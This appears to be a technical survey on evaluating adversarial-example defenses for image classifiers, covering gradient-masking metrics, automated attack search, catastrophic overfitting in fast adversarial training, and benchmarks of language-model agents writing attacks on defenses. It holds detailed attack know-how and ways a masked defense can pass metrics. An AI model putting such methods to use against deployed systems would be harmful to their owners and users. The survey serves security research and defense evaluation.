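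Suppose an evaluator has 20 defenses to check and each adaptive attack takes two and a half hours, for a total of 50 hours. If a metric flags six of them, attacking those first takes 15 hours. To save the other 35 hours, the evaluator has to assume that simple attacks gave accurate results on the remaining 14. Those 14 could easily include a defense like Yin and colleagues' detectors, which were originally evaluated with an attack that optimized the wrong objective. The metric can therefore help the evaluator decide which defenses to attack first, but it is a weak reason to skip the rest.

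Some of an expert's work has nothing to do with gradient masking. AI-Guardian, the defense in Carlini's 2023 paper, covers part of each image with a secret pattern. Its network outputs secretly rearranged labels for these images, and the defense converts them back. An attacker who knows the network but not the pattern or the rearrangement is supposed to fail.

Carlini recovered the secrets one at a time. Changing a single pixel has no effect on the output if the pattern covers that pixel, so a series of these changes revealed the covered area. He then ran ten steps of PGD from each class toward every other class, and the unusually easy class changes revealed the rearranged labels. Finally, he reconstructed the pattern with gradient descent. The attack reduced accuracy from a claimed 98% to 8%.

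GPT-4 wrote all the attack code from Carlini's instructions, sometimes faster than Carlini could have. This saved programming time, but Carlini still had to devise the attack, and measuring the network's gradients would not have suggested it. He became suspicious because the defense's own paper reported that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the image.

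### Searching for an attack automatically

Automating the attack is the main alternative to metrics for saving labor. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) observed that experts mostly recombine known techniques, and wrote a program that searches through the combinations to assemble a new attack for each defense. They call it Adaptive AutoAttack, or A3. Liu and colleagues have a different, faster attack with nearly the same name.

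Each candidate attack combines three choices:

- **The algorithm and its settings.** The program can use FGSM, PGD, APGD, FAB, Square Attack and three others, and it can vary the step size, the number of iterations and the number of restarts. For random defenses, it can also average gradients over several runs.
- **A change to the network.** The program can remove a layer, or replace a layer's derivative with an approximation. It uses the changed network only to compute the perturbation, then checks the result on the real defense.
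- **The loss.** There are five basic losses, including cross-entropy, a margin loss and DLR. Most can use either raw class scores or probabilities, and can aim at a particular wrong class or at any.

Trying every combination on 10,000 images would take far too long, so the search starts small:

1. Run APGD-CE with each possible change to the network and keep the version that it attacks best.
2. Draw 100 test images and try 64 attacks on them. A statistical model proposes each new attack from the results of the earlier ones.
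3. Keep the best 16 and test them on 200 images, then keep the best four and test them on 400. The winner becomes part of the final attack.
4. Set aside the images that the winner breaks, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest until there are three attacks.

One round of steps 2 and 3 takes 11,200 single-image attack runs (64 × 100 + 16 × 200 + 4 × 400). Testing all 64 candidates on the full test set would take 640,000.

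#### Results on 24 defenses

Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models. They gave AutoAttack approximate derivatives too, so that it could attack defenses with parts that have no usable gradient. The table shows six of the models, with robust accuracy in percent and times in minutes on one GPU. For the detector by Stutz and colleagues, the accuracy covers only images that it accepts.

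| Defense | Budget | AutoAttack: accuracy | Search: accuracy | AutoAttack: time | Found attack: time | Search: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal (adversarial training) | 8/255 | 62.80 | 62.79 | 818 | 226 | 761 |
| Feature Scatter | 8/255 | 36.74 | 37.11 | 381 | 302 | 726 |
| k-winners-take-all | 4/255 | 19.82 | 11.11 | 49 | 22 | 189 |
| Random input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30 | 12.14 | 19 | 17 | 99 |
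| JPEG compression and misleading output layer | 8/255 | 15.27 | 5.24 | 261 | 79 | 746 |
| Stutz (detector) | 0.03 | 77.64 | 39.54 | 101 | 108 | 296 |

Yao and colleagues report that the attacks from their search found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples on ten models. Two of those ten results include runs with extra computing time or extra attacks. With the standard settings, the search lowered accuracy by 3.1 to 38.1 percentage points more than AutoAttack did on nine models. On the other 15, the two were within 1.4 points. The search gained almost nothing on the five adversarially trained models from RobustBench. It gained the most on unusual designs, the ones that would otherwise need an expert.

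The fifth row of the table allows a direct comparison because the same network also appears among the 24 without the JPEG compression and the misleading layer. AutoAttack measured 5.15% on the plain network and 15.27% with both additions. Without anyone having to study the defense, the search removed the misleading layer and measured 5.24%, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from masking.

The program also came close to some attacks that experts had designed. It reduced the accuracy of the detector by Yu and colleagues to 3.07%, compared with the 0% that Tramèr and colleagues had reached. The winning attack was fairly weak, which helped because it didn't produce the overconfident predictions that the detector flags. Against the detector by Stutz and colleagues, a sequence of three attacks did worse than the inventors' own best evaluation (39.54% compared with 31.6%), but a sequence of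 eight did better (26.87%).

#### Is the search faster or slower than AutoAttack?

Yao and colleagues say that their attacks are typically twice as fast as AutoAttack where the two are about equally strong. Pintor and colleagues describe the same method as "much more computationally demanding". Both descriptions are fair, because the speed claim covers only the time to run the finished attack and excludes the search for it. The running time was shorter than AutoAttack's on 18 of the 24 models.

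AutoAttack took a total of about 109 hours on the 24 models with the standard settings. The attacks that the program found took 65 hours to run, but the searches took another 192. The total, about 256 hours, was more than twice AutoAttack's time. Including the search, the program took longer than AutoAttack on every model, from 1.2 times as long for the model by Gowal and colleagues to 22 times as long for defensive distillation.

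In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, the searches took about three times as long as the attacks they produced. An appendix derives a limit of at most 4/3 of the time allowed for running the attack, but this assumes that every attack uses its full time limit on every image, and the finished attacks usually needed much less. One of the faster fixed attacks is therefore a better choice for saving machine time. The search saves labor, because it runs unsupervised for an average of eight GPU hours per defense. In a further test, halving the search time made the results worse by no more than 0.4 points, so a smaller allowance may be enough.

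#### What still needs a person

Tramèr and colleagues had written a year earlier that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Yao and colleagues claim to automate only part of the process and leave the invention of new techniques to experts, so they contradict this less than their title suggests. For example, their program can't construct the loss that broke Yin and colleagues' detectors, because none of its losses includes a detector's score. It can only try attacks designed for the classifier and keep the ones that happen to get past the detector.

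Choosing the time limit also takes judgment. On an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network at a budget of 4/255, AutoAttack measured 64.91% accuracy and the search measured 63.56%. An evaluator would probably have taken that agreement as confirmation. When Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 30 seconds per image for each attack, accuracy fell to 17.70%. The longer search and the attack it found took about 64 hours together, which is too long to spend on every defense.

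### Language-model agents

An agent based on a language model can read a defense's code and write new code to attack it, so it is not restricted to a fixed list of building blocks. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents do this. It contains 51 implementations of defenses from the 46 papers whose code ran, and 24 exercises from a self-study course, in which the teachers rewrote known defenses as simply as possible.

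The agent receives the defense's source code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return 1,000 altered images within the budget. An attack counts as successful if it reduces the defense's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

A perfect agent would not score 100% on the real defenses, because some of them are partly robust. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, keeps slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack. The scores below therefore understate how close the agents came to the best possible result. The first two rows are from the March 2025 version, and the last two are from the conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

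| Attacker | Exercises broken (%) | Real defenses broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Several agents combined | 87 | 37 |

The exercises and the real defenses rely on similar ideas, so much of the gap comes from the code. In research code, the relevant lines may be scattered among a thousand others. The models tested in March broke none of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

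Results on individual defenses are similarly uneven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network from 85.0% to 2.0%. No agent produced a working attack on Pang and colleagues' network, which was trained with a modified loss, although AutoAttack alone had reduced the accuracy of a version of that defense to zero. The best agent's attack on "ensemble everything everywhere" left its accuracy at 83.7%, while the corrected expert attack reduces it to 10.9%.

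These 2025 scores are probably much too low for today's models, because coding agents have improved a great deal since then. Nobody appears to have published results on this benchmark for models released in 2026, and its public list of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A new test would need new defenses, because recent models may have been trained on the published attacks on the old ones. In 2025, though, giving the agents the attack papers hardly improved their scores.

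The closest recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that coding agents working without human help devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods. It argues that such automated research should become the minimum standard for evaluating defenses.

### Metrics as guides for automated attackers

Automated attacks make the shortage of experts a weaker reason to use masking metrics. In the March 2025 tests, an agent's attempt on one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, and the whole benchmark apparently took 24 to 56 hours on one GPU. A successful attempt gives an upper bound on robustness, which no masking metric does. Failed attempts are harder to interpret, and a metric may still help with those.

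Carlini and colleagues divided the agent's work into four steps, which show where a metric could have helped. Of the 51 real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 of those differentiable, and produced a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had any gradient for a metric to measure.

The other 11 failures are more promising. In one, the agent invented a gradient for a component that has no derivative, and this gradient just added up the pixel values. The code ran, but the gradient pointed in a useless direction. The agent had in effect masked the gradient itself. A check such as Slope, which compares the predicted rise in the loss with the actual one, would probably have exposed the mistake in a single step. But when an attack got stuck on obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix,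 so a warning alone would not have been enough for the models of 2025, though a more capable agent could make better use of one.

The opportunity to save time is clearer with Yao and colleagues' search. The adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network looked robust until the search ran for at least about ten times as long per image. A measurement that takes seconds could show which defenses deserve that extra time. Pintor and colleagues' check for unstable predictions flagged all ten images they tried on a k-winners-take-all network, so it might well have flagged this network too.

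Talluri has built a tool along these lines, AUTO-ART, which screens a model first and then chooses among more than 50 attacks, partly based on a record of earlier runs. The evidence that its screening detects masking is weak and doesn't show that the screening makes the later attacks more successful. Researchers could test this by giving the same automated attacker equal computing time with and without a masking metric, and counting how many more defenses it breaks with the metric.

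## Whether metrics catch masking that routine tests miss

A masking metric can guide an evaluator only if it detects masking that the usual attacks miss. Feature Scatter is one such case among finished defenses. The strongest evidence comes from measurements of one network's gradients throughout training. Running AutoAttack after every epoch takes too long, so developers usually rely on a short PGD attack on held-out images, but masking can make its results misleading.

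### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD computes ten extra gradients for every batch of images. Training on FGSM examples needs only one, but it can fail abruptly, which is called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports such a failure in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

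FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, so the network can do well in training by resisting only steps of that length. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *SORA* by attacking a collapsed network with shorter steps in the same direction. Its accuracy stayed high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for one of 2/255. The loss curve −1 + 6δ − 6δ² likewise rises and then falls, so FGSM jumps over the adversarial region.

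Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the change in the loss surface with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

E[ cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y)) ]

Here η is random noise that shifts each pixel by an amount between −ε and ε, and E is the average over images and noise. If the gradient is the same throughout the allowed region, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the best possible change. If the gradient at a nearby point is unrelated to the gradient at the image, the alignment is about 0. In the collapsing run, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same time. Gomes later proposed using this cosine as a metric for finished models.

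A network with only four filters collapsed in the same way, and it was small enough for Andriushchenko and Flammarion to find the cause. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise, so small random changes to the image switched many of the network's units on or off and changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

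A sudden drop in alignment is more informative than its level. On ImageNet, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, alignment declined gradually over training and no collapse followed.

Gradient alignment revealed nothing here that PGD missed, because accuracy under PGD fell to zero in the same epoch. To be useful, a metric would have to detect masking earlier, or detect it when a short PGD attack also fails.

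### Earlier warnings

Teymourian and colleagues proposed a version of gradient alignment, PertAlign, that requires almost no extra computation. It is the cosine between two gradients that single-step training already computes, or nearly so. The first is the gradient that the attack uses, and the second is the gradient at the resulting adversarial example, which appears during the weight update if the computation continues back to the pixels. For a small step of size α in direction v, they derive

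1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖h⊥‖²

Here h is the rate at which the gradient changes along v, divided by the gradient's length, and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to the gradient. The score therefore falls when the gradient changes direction as the attack moves, but not when only its length changes. Real attack steps are too large for the formula to be accurate, but it shows what the score measures.

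In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign and gradient alignment began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) found a longer warning period with a similar measure, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD. Across three seeds, this cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under ten-step PGD fell.

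Measurements taken once per epoch are too infrequent to reliably show the warning patterns that precede a collapse. Pan looked for these patterns in the per-epoch curves of 11 runs that had collapsed in a public benchmark and found them in only three. A developer who wants to act before the collapse therefore has to measure many times per epoch, which PertAlign makes practical.

A weak attack can miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. The cosine would have revealed the collapse, but so would a few more PGD steps.

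Two other collapsed networks in Pan's study are more informative, because each still had high validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. One had 43.2% accuracy under PGD on the validation images but only 7.5% under AutoAttack on the test images. Its cosine was 0.055, so a developer who multiplied the PGD accuracy by the cosine would have rejected it. Another, simpler clue was its 74.0% accuracy under FGSM, which was about 31 points higher than under PGD, while the gaps Pan mentions in healthy runs are about 15 points.

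The other network's accuracy was 59.2% under ten-step PGD on the validation images and 7.57% under AutoAttack on the test images. Pan concludes that the network had memorized the validation distribution, and points out that accuracy on the test images was only 25.6% under 50-step PGD. But that comparison changes both the images and the number of steps, so ten steps may have been too few. Under either explanation, the network's cosine was a healthy 0.854 and did not reveal the weakness. Its accuracy on unmodified test images did look unusual, at 92.6% compared with about 80% for the runs that stayed robust.

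### TRADES runs that differ only in the random seed

Li and colleagues studied a failure that PGD validation misses more systematically. It occurs in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training from 2019 that minimizes

L(x, y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

The maximum covers all x′ within the budget of x. Here f(x) is the list of the network's class probabilities for x, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalizes changes in the network's output near x. The weight β balances the two terms and is usually 6 for CIFAR-10. Training uses PGD to search for x′, but maximizes the divergence instead of the cross-entropy loss.

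PGD usually gives a fairly accurate result for TRADES. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a large TRADES network with 55.21% accuracy under a 100-step cross-entropy attack and 53.08% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, however, Li and colleagues found that whether PGD was accurate could depend on the random seed. One regular run scored 24.4% under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. An unstable run that differed only in its seed scored 28.7% and 10.4%. A developer who used PGD to choose between them would pick the unstable network, which is about half as robust.

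Seven of ten seeds were unstable at the default setting. Smaller batches, a lower β, a higher learning rate and more classes made instability more likely.

#### The two metrics

Li and colleagues used two metrics to examine these runs. One is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed as a measure of how close an attack is to finishing its search. Let δ be the change that PGD has made to the image, and g the loss gradient at the changed image. FOSC is the most that the loss could still rise if it were a plane with slope g:

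FOSC = max g · (d − δ), over all d with every |dᵢ| ≤ ε

Since δ is fixed, only the product g · d, the sum of all gᵢdᵢ, remains to be maximized. The budget limits each pixel separately, so the best choice is dᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and dᵢ = −ε where it is negative. Each pixel then contributes ε|gᵢ|, which gives

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − g · δ

Suppose the budget is 8, the gradient for three pixels is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), and PGD has changed the pixels by (+8, −8, −4). The first term is 8 × 1.0 = 8 and the second is 4 + 2.4 − 0.8 = 5.6, so FOSC is 2.4. All of it comes from the third pixel, which could still increase by 12 at a slope of 0.2.

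A FOSC value of zero means the gradient offers no further improvement. A high value means PGD stopped while the gradient still pointed elsewhere in the allowed region, as often happens on a jagged loss surface. FOSC is also zero when the gradient vanishes, so a saturated network can get a perfect score. Because doubling the loss doubles FOSC, a threshold chosen for one training setup may not suit another.

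The other metric, step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS), compares the gradients along PGD's path. With gᵢ for the gradient at step i, out of K steps, it is the average over all pairs of steps:

SGCS = (2 / (K(K − 1))) · Σ cos(sign gᵢ, sign gⱼ), over all i < j

SGCS compares all 45 pairs of the ten steps, while Gomes's PGD collinearity compares only the nine consecutive pairs, so SGCS can also reveal a direction that drifts slowly. By the sign rule, an SGCS of 0.2 means that two steps differ in sign on about 40% of the pixels on average.

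In an unstable run, SGCS changed sharply while accuracy under PGD barely moved. This is direct evidence that masking can shift a metric even when it barely affects accuracy under the usual validation attack.

#### The repair

Li and colleagues based their repair on the observation that some unstable runs recovered on their own. They compute FOSC during training and add random noise to the training images whenever it exceeds a threshold. They also use the threshold to exclude some saved versions of the network when choosing the final one. The average gap between accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack fell from 14.7 to 4.5 points, close to the regular run's 4.1.

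### How much credit FOSC deserves

The repair is better evidence than a correlation between a metric and attack results, because Li and colleagues made it after the metric indicated masking, and tests with AutoAttack, which was not used in the repair, confirmed that PGD's results had become more accurate. AutoAttack is a reasonable check here because TRADES networks are ordinary classifiers without random parts or missing derivatives.

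However, Li and colleagues identified unstable runs by comparing accuracy under two attacks, not by using FOSC. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under ten-step PGD than under Square Attack. This routine comparison detected masking that PGD alone missed.

FOSC still has the advantage of needing at most one more gradient after a PGD run, whereas Square Attack may need 5,000 queries per image. But the comparison takes less computation than that figure suggests, because only images that survive PGD need Square Attack. With 200 validation images and 28.7% accuracy under PGD, Square Attack would make at most about 290,000 passes through the network, while one epoch of TRADES on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 takes roughly 1.2 million. Checking after every epoch would therefore add up to a quarter to the training time, or about 5% if done every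 fifth epoch.

The smaller gap also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from FOSC. Random noise might have helped no matter when Li and colleagues added it. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* that noise on the training images was enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting without any metric. Excluding versions with a high FOSC may also explain part of the improvement. A fairer test of the metric would add the same noise at fixed or random times and compare the results.

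Pan ran a control of this kind for a different repair, which resets the network's weights to their running average when accuracy under ten-step PGD drops. On one seed, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.61% with the triggered reset and 49.99% with a reset at a fixed epoch. Most of the benefit came from the reset itself, although choosing the right epoch required knowing when that run would collapse.

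#### Missing error rates

Li and colleagues do not report the value of their FOSC threshold, or how often it gives a false alarm or misses an unstable run. The ten seeds at the default setting are too few to estimate either rate precisely. Even if the threshold had caught all seven unstable runs and given no false alarms on the three regular ones, the true miss rate could be as high as 35% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 63% (each at 95% confidence).

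A developer would need the kind of data on FOSC that Pan reports for the PGD trigger. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its previous best. In every collapse, accuracy dropped by at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch. Pan chose a threshold of 8 points after seeing these figures, so it would probably perform somewhat worse on new runs.

Resetting too late did much more harm than false alarms. On the seed that ended at 50.61%, a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average itself had already deteriorated, and the network ended at 7.94%. A threshold of 3 points caused ten unnecessary resets over three runs, but all three networks still scored between 49.9% and 50.5% under AutoAttack. If the noise in the TRADES repair is equally harmless, a developer could set the FOSC threshold low and accept many false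 alarms. But the reset trigger relies on accuracy under PGD, so it would not detect unstable runs like those in TRADES, where that accuracy stays high.

Nobody appears to have repeated the TRADES experiments. The later studies of catastrophic overfitting support the general idea that gradients can change before accuracy does, but they test different metrics on a different kind of training.

### When a metric becomes a training target

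Once a metric seems to predict masking, a developer may want to train the network to score well on it. The score could then improve without the robustness that it is supposed to indicate. Gradient alignment is the best-studied example, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned it into a training method. Their regularizer, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low alignment to the loss of FGSM training:

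λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y)))

They set λ to 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and to 2 at 16/255. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, averaged over five seeds. They measured robust accuracy using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16 | 0.02 | 73.76 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with a random start | 84.32 | 45.10 | 72.18 | 0.00 |
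| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00 | 47.58 | 58.46 | 28.88 |
| Two-step PGD | 82.15 | 48.43 | 68.65 | 9.92 |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 81.16 | 47.76 | 61.38 | 29.80 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88 | 50.04 | 60.28 | 33.24 |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets, and most of the gain was real. At 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.54% with GradAlign and 42.80% with a random start. At 16/255, accuracy with GradAlign was 20.56% under AutoAttack, 8.3 points lower than under PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion see this gap as the usual difference between the two attacks. They may be right, but some masking is hard to rule out without an AutoAttack result for ten-step PGD training at the same budget.

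In the later benchmark results that Pan lists, GradAlign keeps 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.33% for standard PGD training. But nine other published single-step methods do better, so optimizing the metric directly is not the best way to get a robust network.

High alignment isn't sufficient for robustness either. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the regularizer without FGSM examples, the network did not become significantly more robust. The regularizer still encouraged aligned gradients, but the network had not learned to classify adversarial examples. A developer who judged this network by its alignment could easily have overestimated its robustness.

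Developers can also avoid the collapse without optimizing alignment. Niu and colleagues first replaced GradAlign's comparison of gradients with a comparison of class scores, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then removed the comparison and kept only the noise, which still worked. Because the loss in this method doesn't directly reward alignment, developers can still use alignment as a check.

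The GradAlign penalty makes training about three times slower, because it requires differentiating through a gradient. Teymourian and colleagues argue that it also lowers clean accuracy by constraining the network too much, since it requires stable gradients even in random directions that an attack would not take. The table only partly supports this objection. Clean accuracy at 8/255 is 3.3 points lower than with a random start, but less than one point lower than with ten-step PGD, so most of the loss may be what normally accompanies greater robustness.

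A different risk is that a penalty computed only at points the attack uses can cause masking. Pan tested a term that kept the network's outputs similar at the attack's random starting point and its endpoint. According to Pan, this trained the network to flatten the loss in the direction the attack used, which led to masking. The published results are mixed, since one network trained with such a term still had 49.85% accuracy under AutoAttack.

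Developers can instead use a metric to adjust the attack during training. Wang, Ma and colleagues used FOSC to make the training attack gradually stronger, because fully optimized adversarial examples helped late in training but could do harm early on. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) applies the same idea to fine-tuning. SORA, the training method by Teymourian and colleagues, changes the length of the attack's step:

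α* = 0.02 / (1 − v)

The value v is a running average over batches of the slope along the attack's direction after a step, divided by the slope before it. If the slope halves, v is 0.5 and the largest allowed step is 0.04, or about 10/255. If the slope vanishes, the limit falls to about 5/255, so the attack is less likely to jump over an adversarial region. Training does not directly reward a high v, and the network still has to classify the adversarial examples correctly. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two other single-step methods kept less than 2%.

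## Whether a defense can pass the metrics and still be broken

The main risk of replacing attacks with metrics is that a metric will miss a masked defense and, if nobody runs a stronger attack, the inflated robustness figure will go uncorrected. It is easy to construct a masked network that passes most of the metrics covered so far, and people sometimes build one by accident.

### What each metric would read

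The next table lists six reasons why an attack can fail and the likely readings of three metrics for each. FOSC is the further rise in loss that the gradient predicts when PGD stops. "M" marks a reading that researchers have measured on a network with that problem, and "R" marks one inferred only from the metric's formula.

| Why the attack fails | Gradient norm | FGSM-PGD cosine | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|
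| Sharp curvature | High, alarm (M) | Low, alarm (M) | High, alarm (M) |
| Vanishing gradients | Near zero, pass (M) | Undefined or normal (R) | Near zero, pass (R) |
| Randomness | Normal, pass (R) | Low, alarm (R) | High, alarm (R) |
| Part without a derivative | Zero, pass (R) | Undefined (R) | Zero, pass (R) |
| Detector left out of the loss | Normal, pass (R) | Normal, pass (R) | Normal, pass (R) |
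| Imbalanced loss terms | Normal, pass (M) | Fairly low, alarm (M) | Near zero if PGD converges, pass (R) |

Only six of the 18 entries rest on measurements. Four come from *Measuring the False Sense of Security*: the norm and cosine for networks trained on FGSM examples, and the same two metrics for Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. The FOSC entry for sharp curvature comes from Li and colleagues' unstable TRADES runs, and the zero-gradient entry comes from a study of ballot scanners discussed below.

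Warnings triggered by randomness are of limited use because a robust random defense would trigger them too, and averaging the gradients over many runs may remove them. If part of a defense has no derivative, an evaluator can substitute an approximate one, but the metrics then measure the approximation.

An evaluator who computes the cosine and also flags zero gradients would cover most of the first four rows. They would still miss the fifth row, which includes Yin and colleagues' detectors, because none of these metrics accounts for the detector. They would also miss some defenses in the last row.

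### A saturated network

*Busting the Paper Ballot* studied networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Nobody had added a defense to them, but the task is so easy that some of the networks became extremely confident. For one image of a mark, a network gave a score of 49.2 to "mark" and −48.6 to "no mark". The probability of "no mark" is then

e^(−48.6) / (e^(49.2) + e^(−48.6)) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴³

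The researchers' calculation rounded this to zero, so the two probabilities became exactly 1 and 0. The cross-entropy gradient was then zero for every pixel, much as in the overconfident network by Atzmon and colleagues. A similar-looking image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

One ResNet-20 had a zero gradient at PGD's first step on all 1,000 bubbles tested. Its gradient norm on those images is zero, the best possible reading for anyone who takes a large norm as the sign of masking. Talluri's screening gate, which flags a model when the average norm exceeds 0.1, would let it through. FOSC is

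ε‖g‖₁ − g · δ = ε · 0 − 0 = 0

This value normally means that the search has finished, but here PGD never moved the image, because the sign of a zero gradient is zero.

The cosine works better here, but only if the programmer has planned for this case. FGSM and PGD both return no change, so the formula divides zero by zero. A returned value of 0 would indicate a problem, but software that skips such images would average over only the remaining ones, whose values might look normal.

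A second ResNet-20, trained on a harder set of marks, had a zero gradient at the first step on 179 of 1,000 bubbles. At a budget of 8/255, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left the model with 30.4% accuracy, while APGD with a loss computed from the raw scores reduced it to 0%.

Saturation can make FOSC misleadingly small long before the gradient reaches zero. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient equals the gradient of the gap between the scores multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the correct class leads by 5, then 1 − p is 0.0067. Multiplying both scores by 10 raises the lead to 50 and lowers 1 − p to about 2 × 10⁻²². The classifier's decisions stay the same, but its FOSC at the same perturbation shrinks by a factor of more than 10¹⁸. A network could pass any fixed FOSC threshold by scaling up its scores enough.

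The cosine depends mainly on the signs of the gradient, so this rescaling affects it little until rounding becomes significant. Dividing FOSC by ε‖g‖₁ would also remove the effect of scale, and a zero gradient would then make the result undefined instead of perfect. Pintor and colleagues' first indicator checks for zero gradients directly. Saturation is therefore a serious problem only for evaluators who rely on the norm or FOSC alone.

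### Imbalanced gradients

An imbalanced loss is harder to notice, because the gradient exists and the computer calculates it correctly. The attacker wants to lower the correct class's score and raise a wrong one, and the gradient for one aim drowns out the other. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a single input value and a budget of 2. The following numbers are invented, but they reproduce the situation. Let c be the correct class's score and w the wrong class's score after a change δ:

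- If δ is at least −0.5, then c = 4 − δ and w = 2 − 0.25δ.
- If δ is below −0.5, then c = 4.5 and w = 1.125 − 2δ.

The attacker maximizes w − c, which starts at −2. Moving right lowers c by 1 per unit but lowers w by only 0.25, so w − c rises by 0.75 per unit and the attack goes right. It reaches the edge of the budget at δ = 2, where w − c is −0.5 and the classifier is still correct. The adversarial examples are on the left, where δ is below about −1.69.

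This classifier scores perfectly on almost every metric. FGSM and PGD both end at δ = 2, so their cosine is 1. PGD never changes direction, so its collinearity is also 1. The correct class's score is linear along the attack's path, so the linearization error is 0. FOSC is 2 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 2 = 0. Slope, the ratio of the predicted to the actual rise in loss, is 1.

Ma and colleagues' gradient imbalance ratio compares the two aims directly. If the gradient values sum to 12 over the pixels where lowering the correct score dominates, and to 3 over the pixels where raising the wrong score dominates, the ratio is 4. In the one-pixel example, lowering the correct score dominates everywhere, so the ratio is infinite and the metric would detect the problem.

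On real networks, the ratio is a less reliable sign of how much PGD overestimates a defense. PGD's figure for a defense called MART was 4.9 percentage points above AutoAttack's, and its figure for one called Sense was 26.4 points above, but MART had the higher ratio.

#### Why the usual warning signs stayed silent

Ma and colleagues checked four imbalanced defenses for Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs and found none. Against Adversarial Interpolation, for example, the iterative attack PGD succeeded on more images than FGSM (27.5% versus 23.1%), as it should. PGD with an unlimited budget always succeeded. Attacks transferred from an undefended network succeeded on only 10.9% of images, and 100,000 random guesses per image found no adversarial examples for 1,000 images on which PGD had failed.

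The black-box attack SPSA succeeded on 24.8%, slightly less than PGD. This offers little reassurance, because SPSA estimates the slope of a loss, and an imbalanced loss hinders it just as it hinders PGD. With a loss that separated the two aims at first, SPSA succeeded on 40.3%. A black-box attack therefore independently checks the gradient, but not the loss.

More computation didn't help much either. One hundred restarts of 400 steps each lowered Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy only from 72.5% to 70.7%. In the one-pixel example, a random start would land left of −0.5 more than a third of the time, and PGD would then find the adversarial region. With thousands of pixels, random starts rarely land where PGD can succeed.

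#### Margin decomposition against AutoAttack

Their remedy, the margin decomposition (MD) attack, pursues only one of the two aims for its first 20 steps and both for the next 80. The aim it pursues first alternates from one restart to the next. In the one-pixel example, raising w alone moves the attack left, directly to the adversarial region.

They also built an ensemble from MD, a version of MD that targets each wrong class in turn, APGD-CE and FAB. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for standard adversarial training and the four imbalanced defenses.

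| Defense | PGD | MD | AutoAttack | MD ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32 | 44.70 | 44.45 | 44.45 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.05 | 45.07 | 36.46 | 36.55 |
| Feature Scatter | 69.35 | 42.16 | 36.65 | 36.25 |
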